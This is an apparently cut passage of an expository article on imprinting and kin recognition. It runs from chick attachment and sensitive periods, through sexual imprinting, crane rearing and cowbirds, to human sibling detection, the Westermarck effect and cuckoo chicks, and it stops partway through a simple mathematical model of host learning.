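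McCabe points out that the isolated chicks might instead have forgotten both balls and fallen back on an unlearned liking for one colour. Bolhuis and Bateson tested this with two objects that differed in colour, shape and pattern. Chicks spent three days with one, three days with the other, and three days with both. Their original preference returned whichever object had come first, so an unlearned liking for one object cannot explain it. With objects that differed only in colour, the chicks moved back towards the first but ended with no clear preference. The first attachment had therefore been dormant, at least when the objects were easy to tell apart. Chicks that have switched to a second object can still imprint on a third, so the first attachment does not prevent further learning.

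Bateson explained these results by separating recognition from control of behaviour. In his model, a chick can store many objects in memory, but they compete for links to a much smaller system that controls approach. The first object takes up much of that system. If the chick stops using the first object's links, they weaken and make room for a second object, but they can strengthen again. A chick may therefore recognise an object that it no longer follows.

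How easily a chick switches also depends on what it met first. Boakes and Panter gave chicks two days with either a live hen or a moving toy windmill, then three days with a moving cup. The windmill group became attached to the cup, but the hen group did not. Bolhuis and Trooster found a similar asymmetry with a red box and a stuffed jungle fowl. Chicks trained on the box shifted towards the fowl after a session with it, but chicks trained on the fowl did not shift towards the box.

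Chicks can switch their preference from one hen to another, though. Kent gave chicks three days with one live hen and then three days with another, and they came to prefer the second. Four hours away from a familiar hen were enough for chicks to lose their preference for her. Bolhuis explains the whole pattern by the chick's predisposition for heads and necks, which favours a hen over a cup but does not favour one hen over another. The predisposition makes it easier to shift a chick's attachment from a box to a hen than from a hen to a box, but it does not help correct an attachment to the wrong hen.

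### How much chicks differ

Most of these experiments tested chicks briefly and reported averages. In *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021) instead used cameras to track each chick for six days as it moved between two screens. Each chick first saw either a blue cube or a green hourglass moving across one of the screens.

After one 14-hour day with the blue cube, 16 chicks spent 62% of their choice time near it over the next five days. Another 16 chicks started with the green hourglass and spent 65% of their choice time near it on the first day of testing, but only 52% two days later. They may have begun to imprint on the blue cube, because they saw it for a long time during the tests and chicks tend to find blue more attractive than green. With three days of initial exposure instead of one, the preference was stable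 for both objects, at 69% on average. In these longer-exposure groups, 14 of the 16 chicks that started with blue clearly preferred the familiar object, but only 10 of the 16 that started with green did, and two of the other six preferred the unfamiliar one.

In two further experiments, chicks spent one day with the blue or green object and then two days with a pink cylinder. When they could choose between the first object and the pink one, they spent on average 63% of their time near the pink one. But 18 of the 31 chicks had no clear preference, while 10 clearly preferred the pink object and three preferred the first.

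Other chicks with the same history chose between their first object and one they had never seen. Those that had started with blue spent 83% of their time near the blue cube rather than the new green hourglass. Those that had started with green spent only 42% near the green hourglass rather than the new blue cube. Both scores mix memory with the attraction of blue, but a rough calculation can separate them. Let *m* be the number of percentage points that memory adds to the score, and *b* the number that the attraction of blue adds or subtracts. Then

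50 + *m* + *b* = 83

50 + *m* − *b* = 42

Adding the equations gives *m* = 12.5, and subtracting them gives *b* = 20.5. These figures are approximate, because they assume that the two effects add together and because the 42% was not reliably different from 50%. They suggest that chicks still had some memory of the first object after two days with another, but that an unlearned colour preference could outweigh it.

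### What closes the sensitive period?

The sensitive period is the time early in life when an animal most readily becomes attached to what it is exposed to. Early estimates of its length were very short. In the 1950s Eckhard Hess reported that ducklings responded most to a conspicuous object about 15 hours after hatching, and hardly at all by 30 hours. But Smith and Nott got chicks as old as 10 days to follow an object that made sounds.

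One reason the estimates differ is that imprinting helps to end its own sensitive period. Once a chick is attached to something, it avoids unfamiliar objects and so has little chance to learn about them. When Hoffman and colleagues forced young birds to stay near a new object, their fear subsided and they imprinted on it. The birds had become unwilling to approach new objects before they lost the ability to imprint on them. An experimenter who records only whether a chick approaches something new cannot tell whether it has lost the willingness or the ability.

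If attachment ends the sensitive period, the period should last longer for a chick with nothing suitable to imprint on. *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* notes that it can last a few extra days. Moltz and Stettner also extended it in ducklings by rearing them in diffuse light, where they could see no patterns. It is hard to give a chick nothing to learn, because chicks can become familiar even with the walls of their pens.

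Attachment cannot be the only cause of the period closing, however, because it also closes in chicks kept in the dark. The thyroid hormone T3 plays a large part in the timing. McCabe reports that T3 in the brain peaks around hatching and rises further when a chick imprints. Drugs that block the enzyme that makes T3 also prevent imprinting. Injecting T3 can reopen the period after it has closed, allowing chicks to imprint four or six days after hatching, but McCabe reports that it cannot extend the period beyond about day 10.

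T3 seems to work partly by altering inhibition in the brain. GABA, a chemical that usually makes nerve cells less active, acts on two types of receptor, GABA-A and GABA-B. In *GABA-A and GABA-B Receptors in Filial Imprinting*, Aoki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) found that chicks' brains came to express more of the A type and less of the B type between the first and fifth days after hatching. They then injected drugs into the IMM, the chick's memory store for imprinting, and trained the chicks with a rotating blue Lego block. On day 1, activating A receptors or blocking B receptors suppressed imprinting. On day 4, when untreated chicks no longer imprinted, blocking A receptors or activating B receptors made chicks able to imprint again.

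Activating A receptors or blocking B receptors also cancelled the effect of injected T3, which suggests that the receptors act at a later step than the hormone. The control chicks had a syringe inserted into the brain but received no fluid, so the experiment did not fully separate the drugs' effects from the effects of injecting fluid. But injecting fluid would not by itself explain why drugs with opposite actions had opposite effects. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* proposes that B receptors reduce the release of GABA, making the IMM easier to excite and more open to learning.

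An anaesthetic can also keep the sensitive period open. Chicks given a mixture of ketamine and xylazine on the day they hatched could still imprint on a model fowl eight days later, while untreated chicks could not. Ketamine blocks a receptor that imprinting requires, so it may have kept the period open by preventing the learning that normally helps close it.

A chick can still learn flexibly in other tasks after the sensitive period for imprinting ends. *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks* reports that imprinted chicks did better than unimprinted ones at tasks in which they had to switch or reverse what they had learned.

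### From parent to mate

Many young birds also learn from their early companions what a mate should look like, a process called sexual imprinting. A bird's filial and sexual preferences can differ, although Lorenz treated sexual imprinting as a consequence of filial imprinting. Vidal gave male chicks an artificial object for 15 days, starting on day 1, day 16 or day 31, and tested their sexual preferences at five months. The two groups exposed earlier had preferred the object as chicks, but did not prefer it as a sexual partner. The group exposed last had shown no clear filial preference for it, but strongly preferred it sexually. Correcting a young bird's filial attachment may therefore not correct its later sexual preference.

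In a classic experiment, Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise zebra finches. *In humans, only attractive females fulfil their sexually imprinted preferences* recounts that the young zebra finches later sought Bengalese finches as mates, even if they had shared the nest with siblings of their own species and had adult zebra finches around them. Immelmann thought that parental care created the necessary bond. When Carel ten Cate later gave young zebra finches one parent of each species, the males grew up to court their own species. The zebra finch parents had interacted more with the young, so this preference need not have been inborn. Ten Cate then manipulated the amount of interaction and confirmed that it influenced the males' later choice.

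Kruijt and Meeuwissen tested whether such a preference can be reversed. They left male zebra finches with Bengalese finch foster parents for 40 days and then isolated them. At 100 days, males raised this way strongly preferred to sing to Bengalese females. Males that skipped the early tests and lived with a female zebra finch for three months came to prefer zebra finches. Other males had a series of preference tests between days 100 and 120, before living with a zebra finch. Their preference shifted somewhat, but they still favored Bengalese finches afterwards. Courting during the tests seems to have consolidated the early preference. After the same upbringing, an attachment could therefore last or apparently be overwritten, depending on what the bird did as a young adult.

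Mammals can also learn the wrong species. In *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (1998), Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues swapped newborn lambs and kids between sheep and goat mothers. Goats raised 21 lambs and sheep raised 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. The young grew up in mixed groups, so they also saw plenty of their own species. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that they played and groomed like their foster species, but climbed, browsed, fought and called like their own.

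As adults, both sexes preferred to mate with the foster mother's species, males more strongly than females. The researchers then moved them into flocks of their own species for three years. The males' preferences hardly changed, but within one or two years the females mated only with their own species. The females' early sexual preference appeared to be overwritten, although they kept some social interest in females of the foster species.

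An earlier experiment found that males were more flexible. Price and Tomlinson (1979), in *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, took 27 male lambs and 27 male kids from their mothers before they had suckled. They raised 15 of each in mixed pairs, and the rest with a partner of their own species. At about eight months, each animal could choose to stand near a small herd of male sheep or male goats. Animals raised in mixed pairs spent more time near the other species than those raised with their own. After roughly 60 to 90 days among their own species, this difference had largely disappeared.

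The two results are compatible. Price and Tomlinson's animals had grown up with another youngster rather than a foster mother, and the test measured which males they liked to be near rather than which females they would mate with. The goats were also livelier than the sheep and attracted even some lambs that had never lived with a goat. A mother's influence on mating may last longer than a companion's influence on social preference. To find out, someone would have to compare mothers and companions using the same test.

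The sex difference needs cautious interpretation too. In mallards, males raised by another species usually courted that species, while females chose other mallards, which once seemed to show that females had an inborn preference for their own species. Later experiments with white and wild-coloured mallards found that females mated with whichever males courted them most. When males courted equally, females tended to choose the type they had grown up with. Kendrick's group attributed the difference in sheep and goats to the early effects of sex hormones on the brain, but persistent courtship by males of their own species could also have helped change the females' behaviour.

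### Raising cranes in disguise

For conservationists, preventing misimprinting is safer than hoping it will reverse. Only about 20 whooping cranes remained in the wild by the early 1940s, and captive breeding later became part of the effort to save them. One captive female, Tex, had imprinted on people and would not accept a male crane. The crane biologist George Archibald spent several springs dancing with her as a male crane would, to bring her into breeding condition for artificial insemination. She produced a chick in 1982.

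Foster parents of a related species caused a different problem. From 1975, biologists moved nearly 300 whooping crane eggs into the nests of wild sandhill cranes in Idaho. The sandhill cranes cared for the chicks well, and the young that survived learned to migrate with them. But the young whooping cranes had learned the wrong model for a mate from their foster parents. They did not form breeding pairs with each other, and the project ended.

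Keepers at several centres therefore began to disguise themselves when raising crane chicks. They wore loose costumes that hid their faces and body outlines, and they did not speak near the chicks. They used a hand puppet shaped like an adult crane's head to teach the chicks to feed, and played recordings of crane calls. The chicks could also see or hear real cranes. These methods removed cues that might have attached a chick to people and replaced them with some of the cues that a crane parent provides. From 2001, costumed pilots in ultralight aircraft led young whooping cranes from Wisconsin to Florida, and the birds later made the journey by themselves.

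Many of these cranes paired with other whooping cranes, so the method largely avoided the earlier mistake. But they raised few chicks. Biting flies drove some off their nests, and biologists suspected that growing up without real parents had also left them poorly prepared to raise chicks. The US Fish and Wildlife Service ended its support for the aircraft-led migrations in 2016 and favoured methods that gave chicks more contact with adult cranes. Chicks may learn from their parents how to raise young, as well as which species they belong to.

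### The cowbird's password

Other species raise brown-headed cowbirds, yet young cowbirds leave their hosts, join flocks of cowbirds and breed with them. A cowbird that simply learned its foster parents' appearance would misimprint and later try to mate with warblers or sparrows.

In 2001 Mark Hauber, Stefani Russo and Paul Sherman proposed that cowbirds use a "password". Young cowbirds respond innately to the chattering call of adult cowbirds by approaching the caller and learning about it. Their genes do not have to encode a cowbird's whole appearance or song, because the call can lead them to learn from a bird that has both. Hosts do not give this call, so they do not set off the same learning, however much time they spend with the chick.

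Hauber and colleagues found that cowbird nestlings from about six days old begged more at recordings of cowbird chatter than at recordings of other species' calls. Older cowbirds also approached the chatter more readily. A nestling might already have heard a passing cowbird, so its begging does not prove that the response is inborn. The older birds' approach also does not show that the chatter improves learning. Matthew Louder and colleagues tested that in 2019 by pairing recorded songs with either the chatter or another sound. Young male cowbirds later sang more accurate copies of the songs they had heard with the chatter.

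The password is probably not the only safeguard. In another experiment, Hauber's group dyed the feathers of some young cowbirds and found that the birds preferred companions of their own colour. They seem to have used their own plumage as a template, which a foster parent's appearance could not alter. Even so, cowbirds can learn the wrong species. When Todd Freeberg, Andrew King and Meredith West housed young males with canaries and no adult cowbirds, the males later courted canaries.

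## How do people recognise their siblings, and when do they get it wrong?

People usually know who their siblings are because somebody has told them. But Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, doubt that people relied mainly on being told during human evolution. The same kinship term can cover both genetic relatives and non-relatives, since an "aunt" may be a parent's sister or an uncle's wife. Relatives also have different genetic interests. If a woman has two sons by one man and a daughter by another, she is equally related to all three, but each son is twice as closely related to his brother as to his half-sister. She therefore gains from teaching each son to treat his brother and half-sister alike, even though he gains from favouring his brother.

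If people rely on cues to recognise their siblings, as other animals do, the cues should sometimes mislead them. Researchers cannot swap human babies between homes as they swap ground squirrel pups, so the evidence comes from surveys and from societies that raised unrelated children together.

### Two cues and one estimate

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the mind keeps an estimate of relatedness, or kinship index, for every familiar person. A higher estimate makes us more willing to help that person and less sexually interested in them. Selection could favour helping relatives by Hamilton's rule, and avoiding sex with them because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant.

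The estimate is based on two cues. The first is *maternal perinatal association*, which means seeing one's mother care for a newborn. For most of human history, a baby that a woman nursed for months was very probably her own. Only an older sibling can see this, because the younger one was not yet born when the older one was a baby. A younger sibling has to use the second cue, *coresidence*, which is the number of years the two live together while growing up. Coresidence is less reliable, since cousins and unrelated children may also live nearby.

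In the model, the estimate is high whenever the maternal cue is present, and further years together make little difference. Without the maternal cue, the estimate rises slowly with each year of coresidence. If the cues acted on behaviour separately, their effects would add up instead.

The model also predicts that unrelated children who grow up together will become more generous towards each other and less attracted to each other, because the same mistaken estimate of kinship controls both responses. Siblings who grow up apart should show neither effect.

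### What the surveys found

The 2007 paper combined surveys of more than 600 people, mainly American students. In one, 154 students reported on 287 siblings. They said how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Other participants said how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling. Another group ranked 19 offences, including sex and marriage between an unnamed brother and sister, by how wrong they were. The researchers expected people's feelings about their own siblings to influence these moral judgements.

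Lieberman and colleagues then calculated how closely each measure was correlated with years of coresidence:

| Measure | Maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Sexual disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Sexual disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.41 means that coresidence accounts for about 17% of the variation in altruism (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Coresidence predicted all four measures when the maternal cue was absent and none when it was present. The statistical evidence for a difference between the two columns was weakest for moral opposition, which had the smallest sample. People with the maternal cue were also more altruistic, averaging 8.49 on a scale from 0 to 16, compared with 6.97 for the rest. People without the cue reached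 the same level after roughly 14 to 18 years of living together.

When the maternal cue was absent, moral opposition to incest rose only with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex. If long coresidence were just a sign of a stable or traditional family, living with a sibling of either sex should have gone with stronger opposition. Coresidence also did not predict how generous people were in general.

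The maternal cue is harder to isolate. Nearly everyone without it was a younger sibling, so the table comes close to comparing younger siblings with older ones. Among older siblings alone, those with the cue were more altruistic, but those without it mostly had step-siblings or half-siblings through the father. The researchers recorded the cue as present if a participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother. They did not ask what participants had seen. A boy who watched his mother feed an adopted baby every day would be recorded as lacking the cue. The measure therefore cannot detect a misfire of the maternal cue, which would be the most informative case.

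The basic pattern for altruism has held up in later samples. Sznycer and colleagues ran six studies in the United States, Belgium, Argentina and Dominica. In Dominica, they interviewed people in a village of about 600 and asked, among other things, whether they would serve some of a sibling's jail sentence. In the first five studies, the correlation between coresidence and altruism was between 0.35 and 0.63 without the maternal cue, and between −0.28 and −0.03 with it. One of the Californian samples matches the 2007 altruism sample in age range, average age and spread of ages, so it may not be independent.

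The sixth study, in Argentina, measured the maternal cue only by whether the participant had lived with the sibling during the sibling's first year, without asking about a shared mother. The pattern was similar but weaker, with correlations of 0.19 and −0.06. That might mean certainty about a shared mother had inflated the other results. But the Argentine study also measured altruism with a single question, and most people gave nearly the highest answer, which left little variation to explain.

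Seeing one's *father* with a newborn had no detectable effect in these studies, which makes some sense because a man may unknowingly raise another man's child. However, few participants had seen only one parent with the newborn, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

There is also some physiological evidence for sexual aversion. Sznycer and colleagues describe a Belgian experiment that recorded young women's facial muscle activity while they imagined sexual acts with a brother or with their partner. The longer a woman had lived with an older brother, the stronger her facial signs of disgust when she imagined sexual acts with him.

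### Marriages between people raised together

The Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that children who grow up in close contact later feel little sexual desire for each other. This is now called the Westermarck effect. The best-known tests come from Israeli kibbutzim and Taiwan, where many unrelated children grew up together.

On many kibbutzim (communal settlements), children slept and ate in a children's house with a small group of peers their age. They did not see their own mothers nursing these peers, so in the model any effect would have to come from coresidence. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised on kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same peer group. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, notes that 12 of these 14 couples had joined the same group only after the age of three.

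Whether 14 is a low number depends on how many marriages we should expect by chance. If each person had four possible partners in the peer group and chose at random from 200 in total, 4/200 of the marriages, or about 55, would have been within the group. With 800 possible partners in total, the expected number would be 14, which is what Shepher found. Young people also left for military service and met others there, and women often marry men a few years older. Either pattern would reduce marriages between peers without any aversion. The late start of most of the 14 couples is better evidence for Westermarck, assuming that most peers had been together since infancy, but it rests on very few marriages.

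Taiwanese "minor marriages" avoid much of this problem, because parents chose the couple. A family adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her with the son she would later marry. In the more prestigious "major marriages", the bride joined her husband's family as a young adult. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied the histories of more than 14,000 women and found that minor marriages produced roughly 30% fewer children than major marriages and were about three times as likely to end in divorce.

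These differences could have other causes. Adopted girls often came from poor homes, and some foster families treated them badly, which could have harmed their health or made them resent the marriage. The families that chose minor marriage may also have been poorer. Wolf's best reply is that fertility was lowest for the girls adopted youngest and rose with age at adoption, but changed much less after the age of three. Poverty and low prestige do not readily explain that pattern, though poor health might if girls suffered more when they left their own mothers earlier.

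Some of the boys probably also saw their mothers nursing the adopted girls, so the maternal cue, as well as coresidence, may have led them to respond to the girls as sisters. According to Sznycer and colleagues, Lieberman later found that the two cues together could account for the fertility pattern. But Luo reports that she and Donald Symons also warned that birth records are very indirect evidence of people's feelings. Couples can have few children for many reasons, and we cannot tell from the records whether they felt disgust, boredom or resentment.

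Marriage records also leave out the other part of the predicted error, greater generosity. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel looked for both parts by surveying people raised on kibbutzim. Giang and colleagues report that participants who had lived with their peers for longer were more averse to sex with them and more altruistic towards them. This is the most direct evidence that the two effects occur together in error, because the peers were unrelated and the survey measured feelings.

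Shor and Simchai (2012), in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, challenge this account. They interviewed people who had grown up on kibbutzim. Many recalled being attracted to their peers, and almost none described any aversion. Memories from decades earlier may be inaccurate, but the interviews are hard to reconcile with strong and widespread disgust. They are easier to reconcile with a weaker effect, in which growing up together reduces desire without producing revulsion. The survey found that feelings varied with years of coresidence, which could be true even if most people felt indifferent or mildly attracted to their peers.

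There is less evidence on siblings who grow up apart. Irene Bevc and Irwin Silverman found that siblings who had been separated for a long time in early childhood were more likely to report intercourse with each other, but not other kinds of sexual contact. This partly supports the model. Siblings who first meet as adults would be a better test, but they usually meet because they have learned that they are related, and knowing this could affect how they feel. Testing the model properly requires siblings who have neither the cues nor the knowledge. Nobody can run that experiment on people, but in Damaraland mole-rats, unfamiliar brothers and sisters bred readily.

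### Do the first few years matter most?

Shepher thought that contact in the first six years of life produced the aversion, and Wolf thought that the first three were enough. The Westermarck effect would then have a sensitive period, like imprinting in birds. Lieberman and colleagues disagreed. In their surveys, total years of coresidence generally predicted altruism and aversion better than the age at which coresidence began. But people who start living together earlier usually do so for longer. The participant's age at the start and total coresidence were so closely correlated (between −0.79 and −0.92) that the surveys could not reliably separate their effects. For the ranked measure of disgust, starting age was the better predictor.

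Luo reasoned that siblings born less than three years apart have more intense contact in early childhood. He asked 322 students in Wuhan, China, whose only sibling was of the opposite sex, how they would react to a brother and sister who had begun a sexual relationship. Among the 75 men without the maternal cue, those within three years of their sister's age scored 9.85 for aversion, and the others scored 7.15. Most of this difference remained after Luo allowed for the total time the siblings had lived together. Age gap made no reliable difference among women, or among men with the maternal cue.

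Luo had predicted an effect only in this group, which makes the result more persuasive. But the group was small, and most of these men had lived with their sisters since infancy, whatever the age gap. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when children first meet at five or ten. Siblings close in age may also play together more throughout childhood, which could explain the result. The Taiwanese records are better evidence that the early years matter, because the girls arrived at different ages.

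### Recent tests and mixed results

Researchers have continued to test parts of the model since 2020, but seldom in the form that Lieberman and colleagues proposed. In Gyuris and colleagues' study of patchwork families, closer genetic relatedness was associated with better sibling relationships only among people who had *not* lived together as children. This suggests that living together can make up for a lack of shared genes. But only two of the siblings with whom the 136 participants in the co-residence group had lived were step-siblings, so the study provides evidence about half-siblings but very little about unrelated children.

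In *Good Friends, Better Enemies?*, Salmon and Hehman (2021) found nearly the reverse. They asked 364 young Americans how much they helped, shared with and felt for each of their siblings. Full siblings scored higher than half-siblings, but years of coresidence made no reliable difference. Among half-siblings, more years together went with more conflict. They combined people with and without the maternal cue, which should have weakened the effect of coresidence but not removed it, since under the model coresidence has almost no effect when the maternal cue is present. They also measured everyday kindness, while the earlier surveys emphasised large sacrifices such as donating a kidney, and the two may depend on different things.

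Studies of sexual aversion are no more consistent. Lespiau and Kaminski (2016), in *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, had 140 French women read stories about sex between relatives. Women who had lived longer with a sister felt more disgust, while years with a brother had no reliable effect. The Westermarck effect should produce the opposite pattern. The two estimates were close enough that the difference may be due to chance, but the study does not support the prediction.

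Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed 1,863 adults, of whom 13% reported some sexual contact with a sibling, often beginning in childhood. About half of the cases met the researchers' definition of coercion, so the figure is a poor measure of mutual attraction. Contact was more common between step-siblings and half-siblings than between full siblings. People who had grown up in closer proximity to a sibling reported less contact, but the association disappeared when the researchers allowed for other factors, including disgust and sexual interest in the sibling. In the model, proximity works by changing those feelings, so allowing for them should weaken the association even if the model is right.

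The result for the maternal cue is more damaging, because the cue predicted neither sexual contact nor disgust even before any adjustment. Babchishin and colleagues suggest that differences between questionnaires may explain some of the inconsistency, as nobody has validated a standard measure of these cues.

Researchers have also tested whether women avoid inbreeding more strongly at the fertile point of the menstrual cycle. *No increased inbreeding avoidance during the ovulatory phase of the menstrual cycle* (2022) found no such increase and cast doubt on two earlier reports, one of which claimed that women have less contact with male relatives on their fertile days. This removes some of the evidence for specialised inbreeding avoidance in people, but it does not count directly against the sibling model, which does not cover monthly changes.

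### Can people recognise kin by their faces?

A face that looks like our own might also raise the estimate of kinship, in which case it should have the same two effects as the other cues. Lisa DeBruine reported a similar pattern in 2005. Participants trusted opposite-sex faces more if researchers had altered the faces to resemble them, but found these faces less attractive for a short-term relationship. In other experiments, people, especially men, were more willing to help children who looked like them.

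These effects have been unreliable. In Giang and colleagues' study, students did not cooperate more with faces like their own, but they did remember those faces better, so they had evidently processed the resemblance in some way. Giang and colleagues also review experiments that blended voters' faces with politicians', only one of which found a general preference for the candidate who resembled the voter.

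Even a reliable preference need not come from a special system for detecting kin. People may learn their family's faces as they grow up and transfer some of their feelings to strangers who look similar. A face is also most useful when family ties are uncertain. A child who has watched his mother nurse a baby for a year learns little more from the baby's face about whether they are related.

### What difference does knowing make?

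A person may know that a stepsister is unrelated and still find the thought of sex with her unpleasant. If this feeling depends on the cue of having lived together and not on belief about kinship, it should be stronger in people who lived with a step-sibling for longer. Lieberman and colleagues tested this in people with older step-siblings or adoptive siblings. Length of coresidence correlated with altruism at 0.38 and with men's sexual disgust at 0.47. The researchers concluded that such cues override beliefs when the two conflict.

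This conclusion is stronger than the data support. The first correlation comes from 22 pairs of siblings and the second from 16. Their approximate 95% confidence intervals run from −0.05 to 0.69 and from −0.03 to 0.78. Both include zero, so the data are consistent with a strong effect of coresidence or with almost none. The researchers reported the correlations as statistically significant because they used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction.

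A larger comparison included everyone with an older sibling, related or not. Coresidence still predicted all three measures of sexual aversion after the researchers controlled for beliefs about relatedness, but beliefs predicted none of them after the researchers controlled for coresidence. Similarly, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) found in *Does morality have a biological basis?* that beliefs had no separate effect on moral opposition to incest.

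Beliefs, however, still clearly predicted altruism after the researchers allowed for coresidence (a partial correlation of 0.29), while the separate effect of coresidence was weak (0.12). Sznycer and colleagues also found that reported relatedness predicted altruism even after accounting for the two cues. People may therefore decide whom to help partly by what they know, even if their sexual feelings depend more on how they grew up. This does not fit well with a model in which a single estimate of relatedness controls both, unless knowledge can also affect generosity separately. The effect may also come from actual relatedness rather than belief, because people's reports about their siblings are nearly always true.

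Knowledge may influence aversion too. Antfolk, Lieberman and colleagues (2018), in *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*, gave 2,353 people in Finland pairs of scenarios about sex between their own named relatives, some involving the participant. Each person chose which scenario they would more want to avoid. The researchers estimated the genetic cost of a scenario as

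cost = *δ*(*r*ₓ + *r*ᵧ)

where *δ* is the expected loss of fitness in a child of the couple, and *r*ₓ and *r*ᵧ are the participant's relatedness to each partner. A participant's relatedness to himself or herself is 1. With a full sibling, the cost is 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.45. With a first cousin, it is 0.075 × (1 + 0.125), or about 0.08.

Differences in cost correctly predicted 83.6% of the choices. The two sibling cues alone are unlikely to have produced such a graded ranking, because few people grow up in the same home as their cousins, aunts and uncles, and the maternal cue cannot identify an aunt. The participants presumably used what they knew about their families. But a forced choice shows only which option people like less. Someone can rank sex with a sibling as worse than sex with a cousin by applying a social rule, without feeling much about either.

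The best evidence that knowing you are unrelated does not cancel the effect of growing up together still comes from Taiwan. The couples knew they were not brother and sister, and their families expected them to have children. Wolf's records include thousands of such couples, compared with 22 pairs of siblings in the survey, and the effect varied with the girl's age at adoption. We cannot tell from the records how these husbands and wives felt about each other.

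## Why do birds feed a cuckoo chick?

The misfires described so far were mostly accidents or arranged by researchers, but cuckoos depend on causing them. The common cuckoo is a *brood parasite*, an animal that leaves its eggs for others to raise. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a female lays about eight eggs a season, each in the nest of a small bird such as a reed warbler. She comes in the afternoon, removes one of the host's eggs, lays her own and leaves, all within ten seconds. Her egg needs about a day less incubation than the host's eggs, so it hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The hosts feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, even when it weighs six times as much as they do.

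This is surprising because many small birds are fussy about eggs. When Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs that did not match the hosts' own into reed warbler nests, the warblers rejected them at 69% of nests. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, notes that some species sometimes reject even very good copies of their own eggs. Some hosts respond to the markings at the blunt end of an egg and ignore those at the pointed end. Yet warblers usually go on feeding a young cuckoo, even though it looks nothing like a young warbler and has a much brighter, redder mouth.

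### How one chick gets a brood's worth of food

A cuckoo chick must get its hosts to keep it and to bring it enough food. Experiments have explained how it gets enough food better than they have explained why the hosts keep it.

Reed warblers will feed many kinds of chick they find in their nest. In experiments published in 1998, Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced a warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a young cuckoo. The warblers fed it, but less than they would have fed a cuckoo, so size alone does not explain how much food a cuckoo gets.

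A cuckoo chick also calls very fast, about 5.6 times a second, compared with 3.6 for a whole brood of reed warblers and about one for a blackbird or thrush chick. When the researchers played cuckoo calls beside the lone blackbird or thrush, the warblers brought it as much food as they bring a cuckoo. Recordings of a reed warbler brood had the same effect. The calls of a single warbler chick did not make parents feed an ordinary brood any faster, so the warblers were not simply reacting to extra noise.

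Reed warblers therefore seem to decide how much food to bring from both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A cuckoo has only one mouth, and makes up for it by calling like a brood. *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?* ruled out two other explanations for the fast calls. The calls do not seem to protect the chick from rejection, since they varied with its hunger and served only to get food. A cuckoo also doesn't need more food than the brood it replaced, since it grew about as fast as four young reed warblers combined, and more slowly than a blackbird chick.

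A warbler chick would gain less than a cuckoo from calling this fast, because the cuckoo has the nest to itself. In a brood of four, a warbler chick that called like a cuckoo would do all the extra work and share the extra food with its siblings.

Hosts bring more food when they hear more calling, and this rule probably evolved before parasites began using their nests. *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird* tested house wrens, which raise shiny cowbirds. The young cowbird has a trembling call made of many short syllables. Wrens brought more food when they heard it than when they heard wren chicks calling at the same rate and loudness, apparently because they responded to each syllable as if it were a separate call. Great tits, which have no history with parasites, responded in much the same way. More calling usually means more hunger in the nest,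 so the rule works well for great tits as long as the calls come from their own chicks.

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, which also grows up alone in its host's nest, uses a visual signal. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, described a patch of bare skin on the chick's wing that is the same yellow as the inside of its mouth. The chick raises and shakes the wing when a parent arrives with food. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reports that chicks got less food after the researchers painted the patches black. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (2005) reports that parents sometimes tried to put food onto the patch itself. This is hard to explain unless they took the patch for a mouth, whereas the change in feeding rate alone might only mean that parents find yellow stimulating.

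### Why learning what a chick looks like can backfire

None of this explains why a bird keeps the cuckoo in the first place. In 1993 the zoologist Arnon Lotem proposed that a host which learned to recognise its own young would do worse than one that accepted every chick, because of the risk of misimprinting. If a cuckoo takes over a bird's first nest, the cuckoo is the only chick there. A parent that learned from it would treat cuckoos as its own young and reject its real chicks for the rest of its life.

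Lotem put this into a mathematical model. A simplified version, which is not his own, keeps the main idea. Suppose that a bird breeds *n* times and that cuckoos parasitise a share *p* of broods. A brood without a cuckoo is worth 1 and a brood lost to a cuckoo is worth 0. A bird that rejects a cuckoo chick recovers a fraction *s* of a brood, for example by having time to nest again. A bird that accepts every chick can then expect

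*n*(1 − *p*)

broods in its life. A bird that learns accepts whatever is in its first nest, so it can expect 1 − *p* from that attempt, just like the accepter. What happens in the other *n* − 1 attempts depends on what it learned. With probability 1 − *p* it learned its own chicks, and each later attempt then yields 1 if there is no cuckoo and *s* if there is. With probability *p* it learned a cuckoo and gets nothing more. Its expected total is

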